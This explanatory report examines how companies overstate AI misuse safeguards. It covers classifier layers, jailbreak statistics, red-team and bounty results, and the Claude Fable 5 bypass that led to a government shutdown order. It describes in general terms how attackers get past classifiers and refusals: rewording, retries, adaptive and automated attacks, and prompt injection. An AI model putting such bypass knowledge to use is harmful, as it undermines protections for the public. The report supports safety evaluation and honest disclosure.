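# Overstated claims about AI misuse safeguards: how they mislead regulators, investors and the public

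## What misuse safeguards do and when a statement about them misleads

A misuse safeguard is a measure an AI company takes to stop people from using its model to cause harm, such as by getting instructions for a chemical weapon or working code for a cyberattack. The best known is refusal, in which the model declines the request. Companies also screen conversations, check who holds an account and look for signs of abuse afterward. They describe these measures in launch posts, in talks with officials, in documents for investors and in system cards, the reports they publish with a model about its tests, risks and safeguards.

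Few people who read such descriptions can check them. A serious test requires red-teaming, in which skilled people or programs spend many hours trying to defeat the safeguard. Companies withhold some of the results because the details would help an attacker. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), for instance, is a redacted version of an internal document. Readers therefore have to rely on the wording, and if it overstates the evidence, they may make the wrong decisions.

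### The layers a request passes through

Any one safeguard lets some misuse through, so the leading companies use several layers, which engineers call defense in depth. The practice is fairly new. In May 2025 Anthropic added classifiers to its Claude Opus 4 model. These are separate AI systems that screen requests or answers and block or reroute those they flag. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a large test of the leading companies' models, reports that OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent several layers of defense in July 2025. The layers are, roughly in order, account checks, an input classifier, the model's own refusal, an output classifier and later monitoring. Some of these run at the same time, and not every product has them all.

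Account checks apply to the user, whatever the request. A company can ask users to prove who they are, shut out certain countries, or move an account to a stricter or looser setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both a stricter and a looser setting for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. Accounts that OpenAI judges risky get a version of Astra that refuses most dual-use security work, meaning work that is useful to both defenders and attackers. Vetted defenders can apply for a looser setting called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit (code showing that someone could attack a given flaw) under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The claim "Astra refuses to write exploits" would therefore be roughly true under standard access but false under Daybreak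 Blue.

The next safeguard is the input classifier, which scans what the user types. It has to run on every message, so companies try to limit the computing power it needs. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to determine only whether a conversation touches on a sensitive subject such as biology or cybersecurity, and passes flagged conversations to a slower model that compares the content with a list of threats. Companies have to judge how easily the classifier should be triggered. For Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities released in June 2026, Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". Users who trigger the classifier get their answer from an older, weaker model.

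Anthropic wants the classifier to stop ransomware and exploit development but allow much routine work on finding software flaws, because defenders depend on that work. An answer from Fable 5 that points out a flaw in someone's code therefore does not by itself prove that the safeguard failed.

If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it. During training, people or other AI systems rate the model's answers, and the model learns from those ratings to decline harmful requests. This is the oldest layer of protection, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, describes such training as not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. A company can test this layer on its own. OpenAI found that Astra, with its other safeguards switched off, refused 91.5% of a fixed set of hostile cybersecurity prompts, compared with 59% for its predecessor,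 GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns in the system card that the figure covers only one layer. Someone who took it as a measure of the whole product would underestimate the protection against those prompts and would still know nothing about attacks outside the set.

The output classifier screens the answer while the model is writing it and can cut it off partway. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper behind Anthropic's system, explains that this classifier can catch harmful material that came from an innocent-looking request, while the input classifier catches attempts to sneak past the output classifier. An answer can also look harmful only when read with the question, so the newer design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) judges the two together. OpenAI also checks the model's internal calculations. If their pattern suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on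 the user's screen until a further check clears or blocks it.

Monitoring continues after the user has the answer. Slower, more powerful classifiers search past conversations for signs of abuse, and they can outperform the live ones because no user is waiting for them. Anthropic requires that it keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can run these searches. A company that finds abuse can restrict or ban the account and retrain its classifiers against the method, which Anthropic said in 2025 it could often do in one to ten days. At the time, Anthropic was also paying outsiders up to $26,000 for reporting a serious vulnerability and hiring firms to watch forums and black markets. These measures reduce how long a successful attack keeps working, but they can't retrieve an answer that someone has already copied. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports "substantial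 limitations" in monitoring generally.

### Jailbreaks, universal and narrow

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to give help its safeguards should block. When a product has several layers of safeguards, people can disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. Shortly after Fable 5 came out, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. In principle, a prompt can get a model to stop refusing while the classifiers around it still work. Whether that counts as a jailbreak depends on whether "the safeguard" means the model's training or the whole product.

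A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons, without being redesigned for each one. A narrow jailbreak works on only one or a few requests. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which get past a classifier but reach only content in the safety margin, which is probably harmless.

Companies worry most about universal jailbreaks because they expect serious harm to require many answers. Anthropic assumes that a would-be attacker with basic scientific training would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build a weapon, so a trick that works once would not help much. The answers also have to be good, and many jailbreaks make the model vaguer or less accurate. Anthropic therefore reserves the phrase "highly effective universal jailbreak" for a method that works across the domain and keeps the answers detailed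 and correct. It treats both properties as matters of degree, so someone, usually the company, has to decide how many requests a method must unlock, and how well, before it counts as universal.

The statement "no one has found a universal jailbreak" can be true even when people have found jailbreaks that work for particular tasks. The trade publication SC Media, citing the system card, reported that a public contest to break Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak, but did produce two that worked for particular tasks. Such narrow jailbreaks can also be serious. Anthropic's draft severity scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The final rating can be higher than the calculated score if a single output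 is dangerous enough, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

No company can currently make an honest promise that nobody will get past its safeguards. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though the effort needed to find them is rising for some systems. Developers know their safeguards can be bypassed. In 2025, Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its protected models would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This estimate covers part of the residual risk, which is the risk of harm that remains with the safeguards in place.

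### Four ways to mislead

An overclaim states or implies more about a safeguard than the evidence supports. The examples use an invented company, Corvane.

Some statements are false. Corvane tells customers that a classifier screens every answer. The classifier runs in the chat app, but businesses that connect their own software to the model get unscreened answers. Such gaps are easy to create because companies sell one model through several products that run on different systems. In the Astra system card, for example, OpenAI discloses that its monitor for AI agents that exceed their instructions does not cover one of the interfaces through which developers use the model.

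A claim can also mislead because it lacks evidence. Corvane advertises that its model withstands expert attackers, but it has only run a list of old jailbreak prompts, and no expert has tried to break the model. The claim may be true, but Corvane has no grounds for making it, and customers will assume that it does. More subtly, a company can cite evidence from a different system. When Anthropic reported results from large-scale red-teaming in 2025, it warned that they came from earlier classifiers, that the deployed ones were smaller, and that the deployed system might be less robust. Without that warning, readers would have had reason to think the deployed system itself had been tested this way, when it had not.

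Half-truths are harder to spot than false statements because every word in them is accurate. After 500 hours of red-teaming, Corvane announces that testers found no universal jailbreak. It leaves out that they found nine narrow ones, two of which produced working attack code. Non-specialists will take the announcement to mean that the testers failed. It misleads them because it advertises a clean result while hiding that the nine jailbreaks exist. Corvane should still keep the wording of those jailbreaks private, since publishing it would help attackers, and withholding information does not by itself create a half-truth.

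Finally, a statement can be true when published and become false later. In March Corvane writes on its website that its safeguards stop every publicly known jailbreak, which is correct that week. By June people have posted a dozen new ones that work, but the claim is still on the website. This is why the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to keep reassessing safeguards that were good enough at launch. A company can also make its statements outdated by changing the safeguard. In August 2026 Anthropic retuned Fable 5's biology classifiers to reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this led to about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model in its tests. Anthropic announced the change, which did not necessarily make misuse easier, but anyone still relying on a description from June was then wrong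 about what the classifiers blocked.

### Overclaims, lies and honest mistakes

A statement can be an overclaim whatever the speaker was thinking, but it is a lie only if the speaker knew it was untrue and wanted others to believe it. Suppose that the marketing staff at Corvane wrote "every answer" without asking the engineers. They made a careless overclaim, but nobody lied. If an executive knew about the unscreened answers and approved the sentence anyway, it is also a lie.

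A company can also be wrong without overclaiming. Say Corvane tests a safeguard carefully, reports the score it got, and learns a month later that a fault in the test inflated it. The report matched the evidence Corvane had at the time, so the error was an honest mistake. OpenAI appears to have made a similar one. According to the change log of the Astra system card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, on September 22, 2026, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. Those scores have nothing to do with misuse, but errors in safeguard scores would ideally be handled the same way, with a dated correction and the reason for it in the document where the error appeared.

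The person who relied on the wrong number is equally misled in all these cases, but intent affects blame and often the legal consequences. Even if the inflated score began as an honest mistake, Corvane's managers are knowingly misleading readers once they learn of the error and leave the score on the website.

### Who relies on the statement, and for what

Users and the wider public are the largest audience for statements about safeguards. A parent decides whether a teenager may use a chatbot, and a hospital decides whether to build one into its software. People who never use the product still share the risk that it helps someone plan an attack, and they decide how much regulation to demand. Most of this audience will see a headline or a sentence in a launch post and never open the system card.

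Safeguards matter to investors deciding whether to buy or hold a company's shares, and at what price, because a weak one can lead to lawsuits, lost customers or the loss of the product itself. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a sister model after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and access to Fable 5 did not return until July 1. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the order a misunderstanding. Whether or not Anthropic was right, the government's belief about the safeguards kept Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks.

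The same episode shows that regulators have to decide whether to let a model stay on sale, restrict it, or demand more testing. They may have technical staff and access that the public lacks, but they still depend heavily on what the developer tells them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra's safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI made that judgment itself under its frontier AI framework, its published plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Overstating a safeguard to a regulator can keep a dangerous model in use, but understating it also does harm if officials then block a model that was safe enough.

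Legal challenges to such statements involve materiality, the requirement that a statement matter to the decision of the person who hears it. The *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising, generally counts safety claims as material. It also sets out the FTC's test of whether a claim is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

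Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must have before making a factual claim. Under a policy statement from the FTC (1984), evidence found later does not excuse lacking it when the claim was made, and a company that advertises "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim.

Puffery is praise too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable person to rely on, and the law usually allows it. *On Puffery* (Tushnet, 2019) quotes a federal appeals court that recognized two forms: a boast no sensible buyer would believe, and a vague claim to be better than the competition. "The most thoughtful AI company on earth" is almost certainly puffery. "Our classifier blocks 99% of requests for help with bioweapons" is not, because the percentage can be measured. "Robust safeguards" is harder to classify, because a casual customer may take it for salesmanship while a security engineer may take it to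 mean that the company has test results to show.

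## What safeguard tests can and cannot show

Researchers and companies routinely summarize a safeguard test with one figure, the attack success rate, which is the share of test attempts that get past a safeguard under a stated set of attacks. Whether a customer or an official can meaningfully compare one company's rate of 1% with another's 5% depends on how each company's testers got their number.

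Testers start with a list of harmful requests. They disguise or rework each one using one or more attacks, send the result to the model, and have a person or another AI system decide whether the answer counts as a success for the attacker. Suppose Corvane, the invented company from the previous section, tests 200 requests and gets harmful answers to six, an attack success rate of 3%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that the name is misleading, because such rates usually count the requests that attackers got answered, however many attempts it took. If Corvane's testers tried each request 50 times, a request that the model refused 49 times and answered once may count as a full success.

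### Choices that move the number

The choice of test requests can distort the measured success rate of jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 "harmful" prompts in one large comparison of jailbreaks and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of ten prompts about political activities, they judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. Models in that comparison answered between 31% and 52% of the prompts without a jailbreak. Prompts like these make a safeguard look worse than it is, and crude requests that any model would refuse make it look better.

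The choice of attacks matters at least as much. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. Readers can use it to compare models on the same attacks, but a good score is little evidence that a model will resist techniques outside the set. OpenAI's Astra system card reports results for static jailbreaks, which are fixed prompts, separately from results for attacks that take several turns of conversation.

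Testers also decide how many tries an attacker gets. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The researchers had graded one answer per request for the older method, but for the new one they had generated 392 answers per request and graded the most promising. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, 50 times each at a setting that makes answers more random. They succeeded at least once on 83% of the requests. In an earlier study with a somewhat different grader, the best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks had scored 88% against the same model. Much of the success credited to clever jailbreaks may have come from repeated tries.

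Graders also make mistakes, and these can differ from model to model. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the grader catches, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate will then average *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attackers truly succeed half the time against two systems and the grader correctly judges 80% of the answers from each. If the grader catches 76% of successes against system A and miscounts 16% of failures, A's reported rate is 46%. If the figures for system B are 90% and 30%, B's reported rate is 60%, so B looks much weaker than A even though the two are equally weak.

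A grader also has to decide how good a harmful answer must be to count as a successful jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that two jailbreaks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. A grader that checks only whether the model refused will count a muddled answer and an expert one as the same success.

Finally, the rate applies only to the version of the product that was tested. In Anthropic's first large test of its classifiers, one tester seemed to have succeeded completely. According to the original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, the cause was an error in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens (roughly a hundred words) after the classifier had flagged the answer. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error, because the classifier itself had worked.

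Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and both tests measure it accurately. Readers often can't check this, because many papers don't explain how the rate was calculated. Some findings don't need a rate, since a single harmful answer proves that a safeguard can fail.

### Retries and clean results

Even an accurate rate can be falsely comforting, because attackers can try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* independent tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

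1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* = 0.1%, the safeguards stop an average of 999 in every 1,000 attempts. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who makes 3,000 has about a 95% chance.

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success and that no try affects the next. Sometimes this exaggerates the danger. Suppose one request in 1,000 always works and the other 999 never do. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but repeating a blocked request never works. A company may also ban the account after a few dozen flagged messages, long before the thousandth try.

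A test that ends with no successes puts an upper bound on *p*, the probability that an attempt succeeds, but doesn't show that *p* is zero. The probability of no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians find the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5% and treat anything higher as ruled out with 95% confidence. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

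If none of 1,000 attempts to get past a safeguard succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Even if the true rate were 0.1%, a test of that size would record no successes 37% of the time. The safeguard's maker could then truthfully report zero successes in 1,000 attempts, and the next person to make 1,000 attempts would still have a 63% chance of getting past it at least once.

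Companies often measure human red-teaming in hours instead of attempts. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady average rate of *r* per hour, the chance that they find none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on *r* of about 3/*T*. Testers in the contest to break Claude Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,000 hours, which is compatible with a rate as high as one every 333 hours. At that rate, a hundred attackers who each spent a 40-hour week on the model would find about twelve, and others could use a method once one attacker posted it online.

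An upper bound calculated from a safeguard test applies only to attackers who resemble the testers. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads. Prompt injection is a different threat from misuse, but the statistics work the same way. A firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on the true rate is about 0.4%. If ten runs of one scenario reveal no more than a single run would, it is about 4%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built an attack aimed at this system and succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time, though on a small sample. The firm's result was calculated correctly, but it covered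 only the kinds of attack in the 72 scenarios, and Rehberger used a different kind.

### Attackers who adapt

All three formulas assume that attackers don't learn. A determined attacker studies which attempts got furthest, changes them, borrows ideas from other people and concentrates on whatever the defense handles worst, so each try is more likely to succeed than the last. An hour of an expert's time may also achieve as much as hundreds of hours of a beginner's.

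In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues argue that such papers usually test against a fixed list of old attacks, or against general-purpose automated attacks that use little computing power. The team tailored its attacks to each defense, used much more computing power and held a contest with more than 500 participants. Its attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, and it judged none of the twelve robust.

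These percentages don't carry over to commercial products. Nasr and colleagues attacked each defense in isolation, whereas a company can run several layers and shut down suspicious accounts. They also allowed themselves a large computing budget, because they were testing whether a defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They caution against ranking the twelve defenses by score, since the tests differed. But the near-zero figures came from testing the same defenses against old attacks, so a low success rate for old attacks is very weak evidence about new ones.

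Security researchers repeatedly saw small variations on known attacks break newly published defenses for image-recognition systems. Nasr and colleagues think that tests of language-model defenses are now more likely to miss this kind of weakness than tests of image-recognition defenses were a decade ago.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers, described in the previous section, much harder than most of those twelve defenses had been tested. Before announcing them in February 2025, it offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could use a single method to make a protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 people took part. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper estimates from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence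 interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

Testers extracted some harmful information, but the headline result left it out because Anthropic counted only universal jailbreaks. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed by that choice and argued that a method that worked on some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic counted this way because it expects serious harm to require many good answers.

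The system that withstood those hours of attack was also a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built a more usable version and tested it automatically with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. Anthropic reported that 86% of the prompts got through without classifiers and 4.4% with them. If each prompt independently had a 4.4% chance of getting through, at least one of 50 tries would succeed about 89% of the time. Anthropic's announcement reports the two results separately, and at that point nobody had tested a practical version against thousands of hours of human attack.

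Anthropic next gave the public a week to try to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline.

The challenge result is consistent with the earlier one. Finding none in 4,720 hours gives an upper bound of roughly one per 1,600 hours, and the challenge produced one or two in 3,700. The comparison is rough because the questions and the protected system differed. Still, anyone who took "none found" to mean "none exist" drew a conclusion that the first test could not support. All four successes in the challenge came at the end, which counts against the assumption of a steady rate. The participants had probably learned from earlier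 failures, although some may have started trying harder after Anthropic added cash prizes on the third day.

Anthropic noted that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone building a weapon could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also kept the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have patched them. It published the outcome three days after the challenge closed, in the same post that announced the original result. Anthropic has since written that the classifiers "came close" to preventing universal jailbreaks.

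In January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported on four systems. Paid testers had tried to get each system to answer eight target questions. A jailbreak counts as high-risk here if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, universal |
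|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Version built for everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Between the first row and the last, high-risk finds per attempt fell by almost three-quarters. The newest version also refused only 0.05% of ordinary queries, so Anthropic didn't get this improvement by blocking everything. Even with zero universal jailbreaks in the last row, a test of that size can't show with any confidence that they have become rarer. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time.

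Testers in the bounty program found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version in more than half a million attempts. But the paper reports in a footnote that experts outside the program did find some, using automated tools and a good deal of effort.

### How much work a jailbreak takes

Some attacker will probably get past a model's safeguards eventually, so the UK's AI Security Institute measures how long its own experts take to do it. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. On the earlier model, the experts needed 10 minutes to find a publicly known jailbreak that worked across requests about biological misuse. On the later one, they had to invent a new jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

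Progress has been uneven across both subjects and models. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the institute (Davies, 2025), reports that safeguards took about five hours to break for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download are about 15 times easier to break, partly because users can switch off the safeguards. The institute found almost no link between a model's score on a science test and its resistance to attack, and it credits the gains mainly to the money and effort that companies put into defenses. A company that has worked hard to prevent biological misuse may therefore have a strong claim about those safeguards but a weak one about its safeguards against fraud.

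In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had jailbroken every model it had tested. Its paper *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that got past both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack took at least 400,000 queries against each system, which cost about $330 and $210 respectively. Those figures exclude months of research, and the institute used accounts that were exempt from bans. Both companies have since added defenses against this attack.

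The institute also found a universal jailbreak for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, within hours, according to the trade publication CybersecAsia. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack requests in every round of GPT-5.6's pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced those particular attacks and took measures against them before release.

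GPT-5.6 nonetheless did much better in another test at about the same time. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of jailbreaking each one reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind responded that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety.

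The two findings about GPT-5.6 don't conflict. The institute attacked the model before OpenAI had made its fixes, FAR.AI used a different set of attacks, and the two groups may have had different access. Both tests were competent, but OpenAI could cite one to support a reassuring statement and a critic could cite the other to support an alarming one.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and depends on their goodwill. Its tests before release therefore cover only the models that companies agree to share.

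Raising the time needed to beat safeguards from 10 minutes to seven hours, or the cost from $300 to $14,000, may well deter attackers with little skill or patience, and it gives the company more time to notice the others. A company with these results can fairly say that its safeguards have become much harder to beat, but it has no basis for saying that its model "reliably refuses" dangerous requests. That claim may be true of plain requests from people who give up after one refusal, but an official worried about weapons will assume it also covers people who keep trying, which none of these tests supports.

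## Claude Fable 5: a launch claim, a bypass and a government order

Anthropic set itself almost that standard before it released Claude Fable 5. In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview, its first model with exceptional hacking ability, only to selected organizations that defend important software. It hoped to offer such abilities to everyone once its safeguards could "reliably prevent misuse".

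On June 9 Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to the same defenders, and Fable 5, with the safeguards on, went to the public. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". Its *System Card* (2026) reports that without the safeguards, the model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 88% of trials, compared with 9% for Claude Opus 4.8, until then the most capable model Anthropic had offered the public.

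### What Anthropic claimed at launch

In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that an outside bug bounty, which pays people for successful attacks, had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". It said outside testing firms had also found none on long agentic tasks, in which the model uses software tools to carry out many steps of an attack. Anthropic added that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short first round of testing. It also wrote that preventing universal jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, so a careful reader of the post had no reason to think Fable 5 unbreakable. Anthropic's stated aim was to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale.

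The system card, published the same day, makes the bounty result look weaker. Contestants in the public bounty attacked Opus 4.8, not Fable 5, behind a very similar set of safeguards. A private contest on Fable 5 itself drew only 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Anthropic acknowledged that contestants could not automate their attacks on a large scale or rewind a conversation after a block, and many real attackers can do both.

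Anthropic's own automated attacker, which could rewind, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of mostly simple hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. That is a large improvement, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* judged the new filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

Anthropic estimated the 1,000 hours from about 100,000 attempts, which works out at 36 seconds each. It gave the figure as "over 1,000" in the launch post and "on the order of 1,000 hours" in the system card. The previous section's upper limit of one universal jailbreak every 333 hours depends on this estimate. If the contestants spent only 500 hours, the limit would be one every 167 hours. Both limits apply only to people like the contestants, working under the contest's restrictions.

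Anthropic also wrote in the system card that it expected its classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". For an official worried about skilled attackers, this was more useful than the "over 1,000 hours" figure. Few people who read that figure would guess that the company would claim only several days against the best attackers.

The UK institute's results may explain why Anthropic was cautious. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to take several malicious steps in a row with software tools. They could not reliably get it to finish a long attack and were still trying when Fable 5 came out. The institute warned against using these times to rank Fable 5 against other models, because its testers had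 to adapt their methods to a new kind of task. On launch day, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, announced "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

"Progress" was accurate, but readers of the launch post could not tell that the institute already had a working jailbreak for single questions. The omission matters because the post also reported an unnamed partner's finding that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-turn requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. On its own, this finding suggests that Fable 5 will not answer a dangerous question, but the institute had shown within hours that a new method could make it do so. Anthropic included both findings in the system card but gave details only of the reassuring one in the launch post. The post's passage comes close to a half-truth, although anyone who opened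 the system card could correct the impression.

### What "no universal jailbreak" promised

A footnote in Anthropic's launch post defined a universal jailbreak as a prompt, script or harness (software that runs the model) that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. The system card defines it more loosely, as a jailbreak that unblocks most or all hacking tasks at once. Under either definition, "no universal jailbreak" would still have been true if the testers had found a method that got answers to many individual questions, or one that worked on a third of all tasks.

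Trajectory Labs, a firm hired by Anthropic, found a way to make Opus 4.8 exploit a Firefox flaw while behind Fable 5's safeguards. Its staff needed five days to adapt the attack to the launch version. The method did not unlock hacking in general, so it did not count as a universal jailbreak. But a hospital manager who hears "no universal jailbreak" may well understand "no serious jailbreak", and most people would consider a working attack on a popular browser serious.

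Anthropic also wrote in the launch post that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of its "production system" on complex, realistic tasks. Trajectory's attack doesn't contradict this, because the model behind the safeguards was Opus 4.8. But the contestants in the 1,000-hour bounty had also attacked Opus 4.8, and the launch post reported that reassuring result without mentioning Trajectory's attack.

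### Amazon's warning and the government's order

Two days after the launch, on the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon called senior US officials about a report by its own researchers, who had gotten around Fable 5's safeguards by rewording requests. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to GeekWire. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the researchers had obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps the details private.

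The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Senior officials described the order that followed as a last resort, according to Fortune (2026).

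On Anthropic's side, a source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The government cited a national security threat but gave no details. Another source, close to the company, said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and that nobody had objected. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the government had never before indicated that it saw Fable 5 as a threat. These accounts may all be partly true, since hours of talks could have taken place without Anthropic seeing the evidence.

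The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Willison (2026) ran a script to record when the shutdown happened and lost access at 9:59 p.m. The government did not publish the order (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026), so outsiders know its reasons only from officials' remarks and from Anthropic.

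Anthropic responded the same evening. It said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. The government had given it only "verbal evidence". Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, the leading companies could release almost nothing. It repeated that it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set by law.

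The same statement contains the version of Anthropic's claim that is nearest to a half-truth: "No testers have yet been able to find a universal jailbreak." Anthropic named the UK institute as one of the testers but did not mention the institute's progress, and it no longer limited the claim to long agentic tasks. It conceded that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and it had published the institute's findings three days earlier. But many people who read the statement, when they most needed to judge the safeguards, had probably never opened the system card.

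Anthropic corrected itself on a different point. In the first version, which Willison copied, it said it had reviewed "the report". It later changed this to "a report that we believe is the basis of the government's directive", a weaker claim that better fits what Anthropic could have known.

### How serious the bypass was

In officials' view, Anthropic would not immediately fix a known bypass in a model that it had itself called dangerous without safeguards. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and had dismissed the finding as isolated. The source said a quick fix or a pause would have prevented the order.

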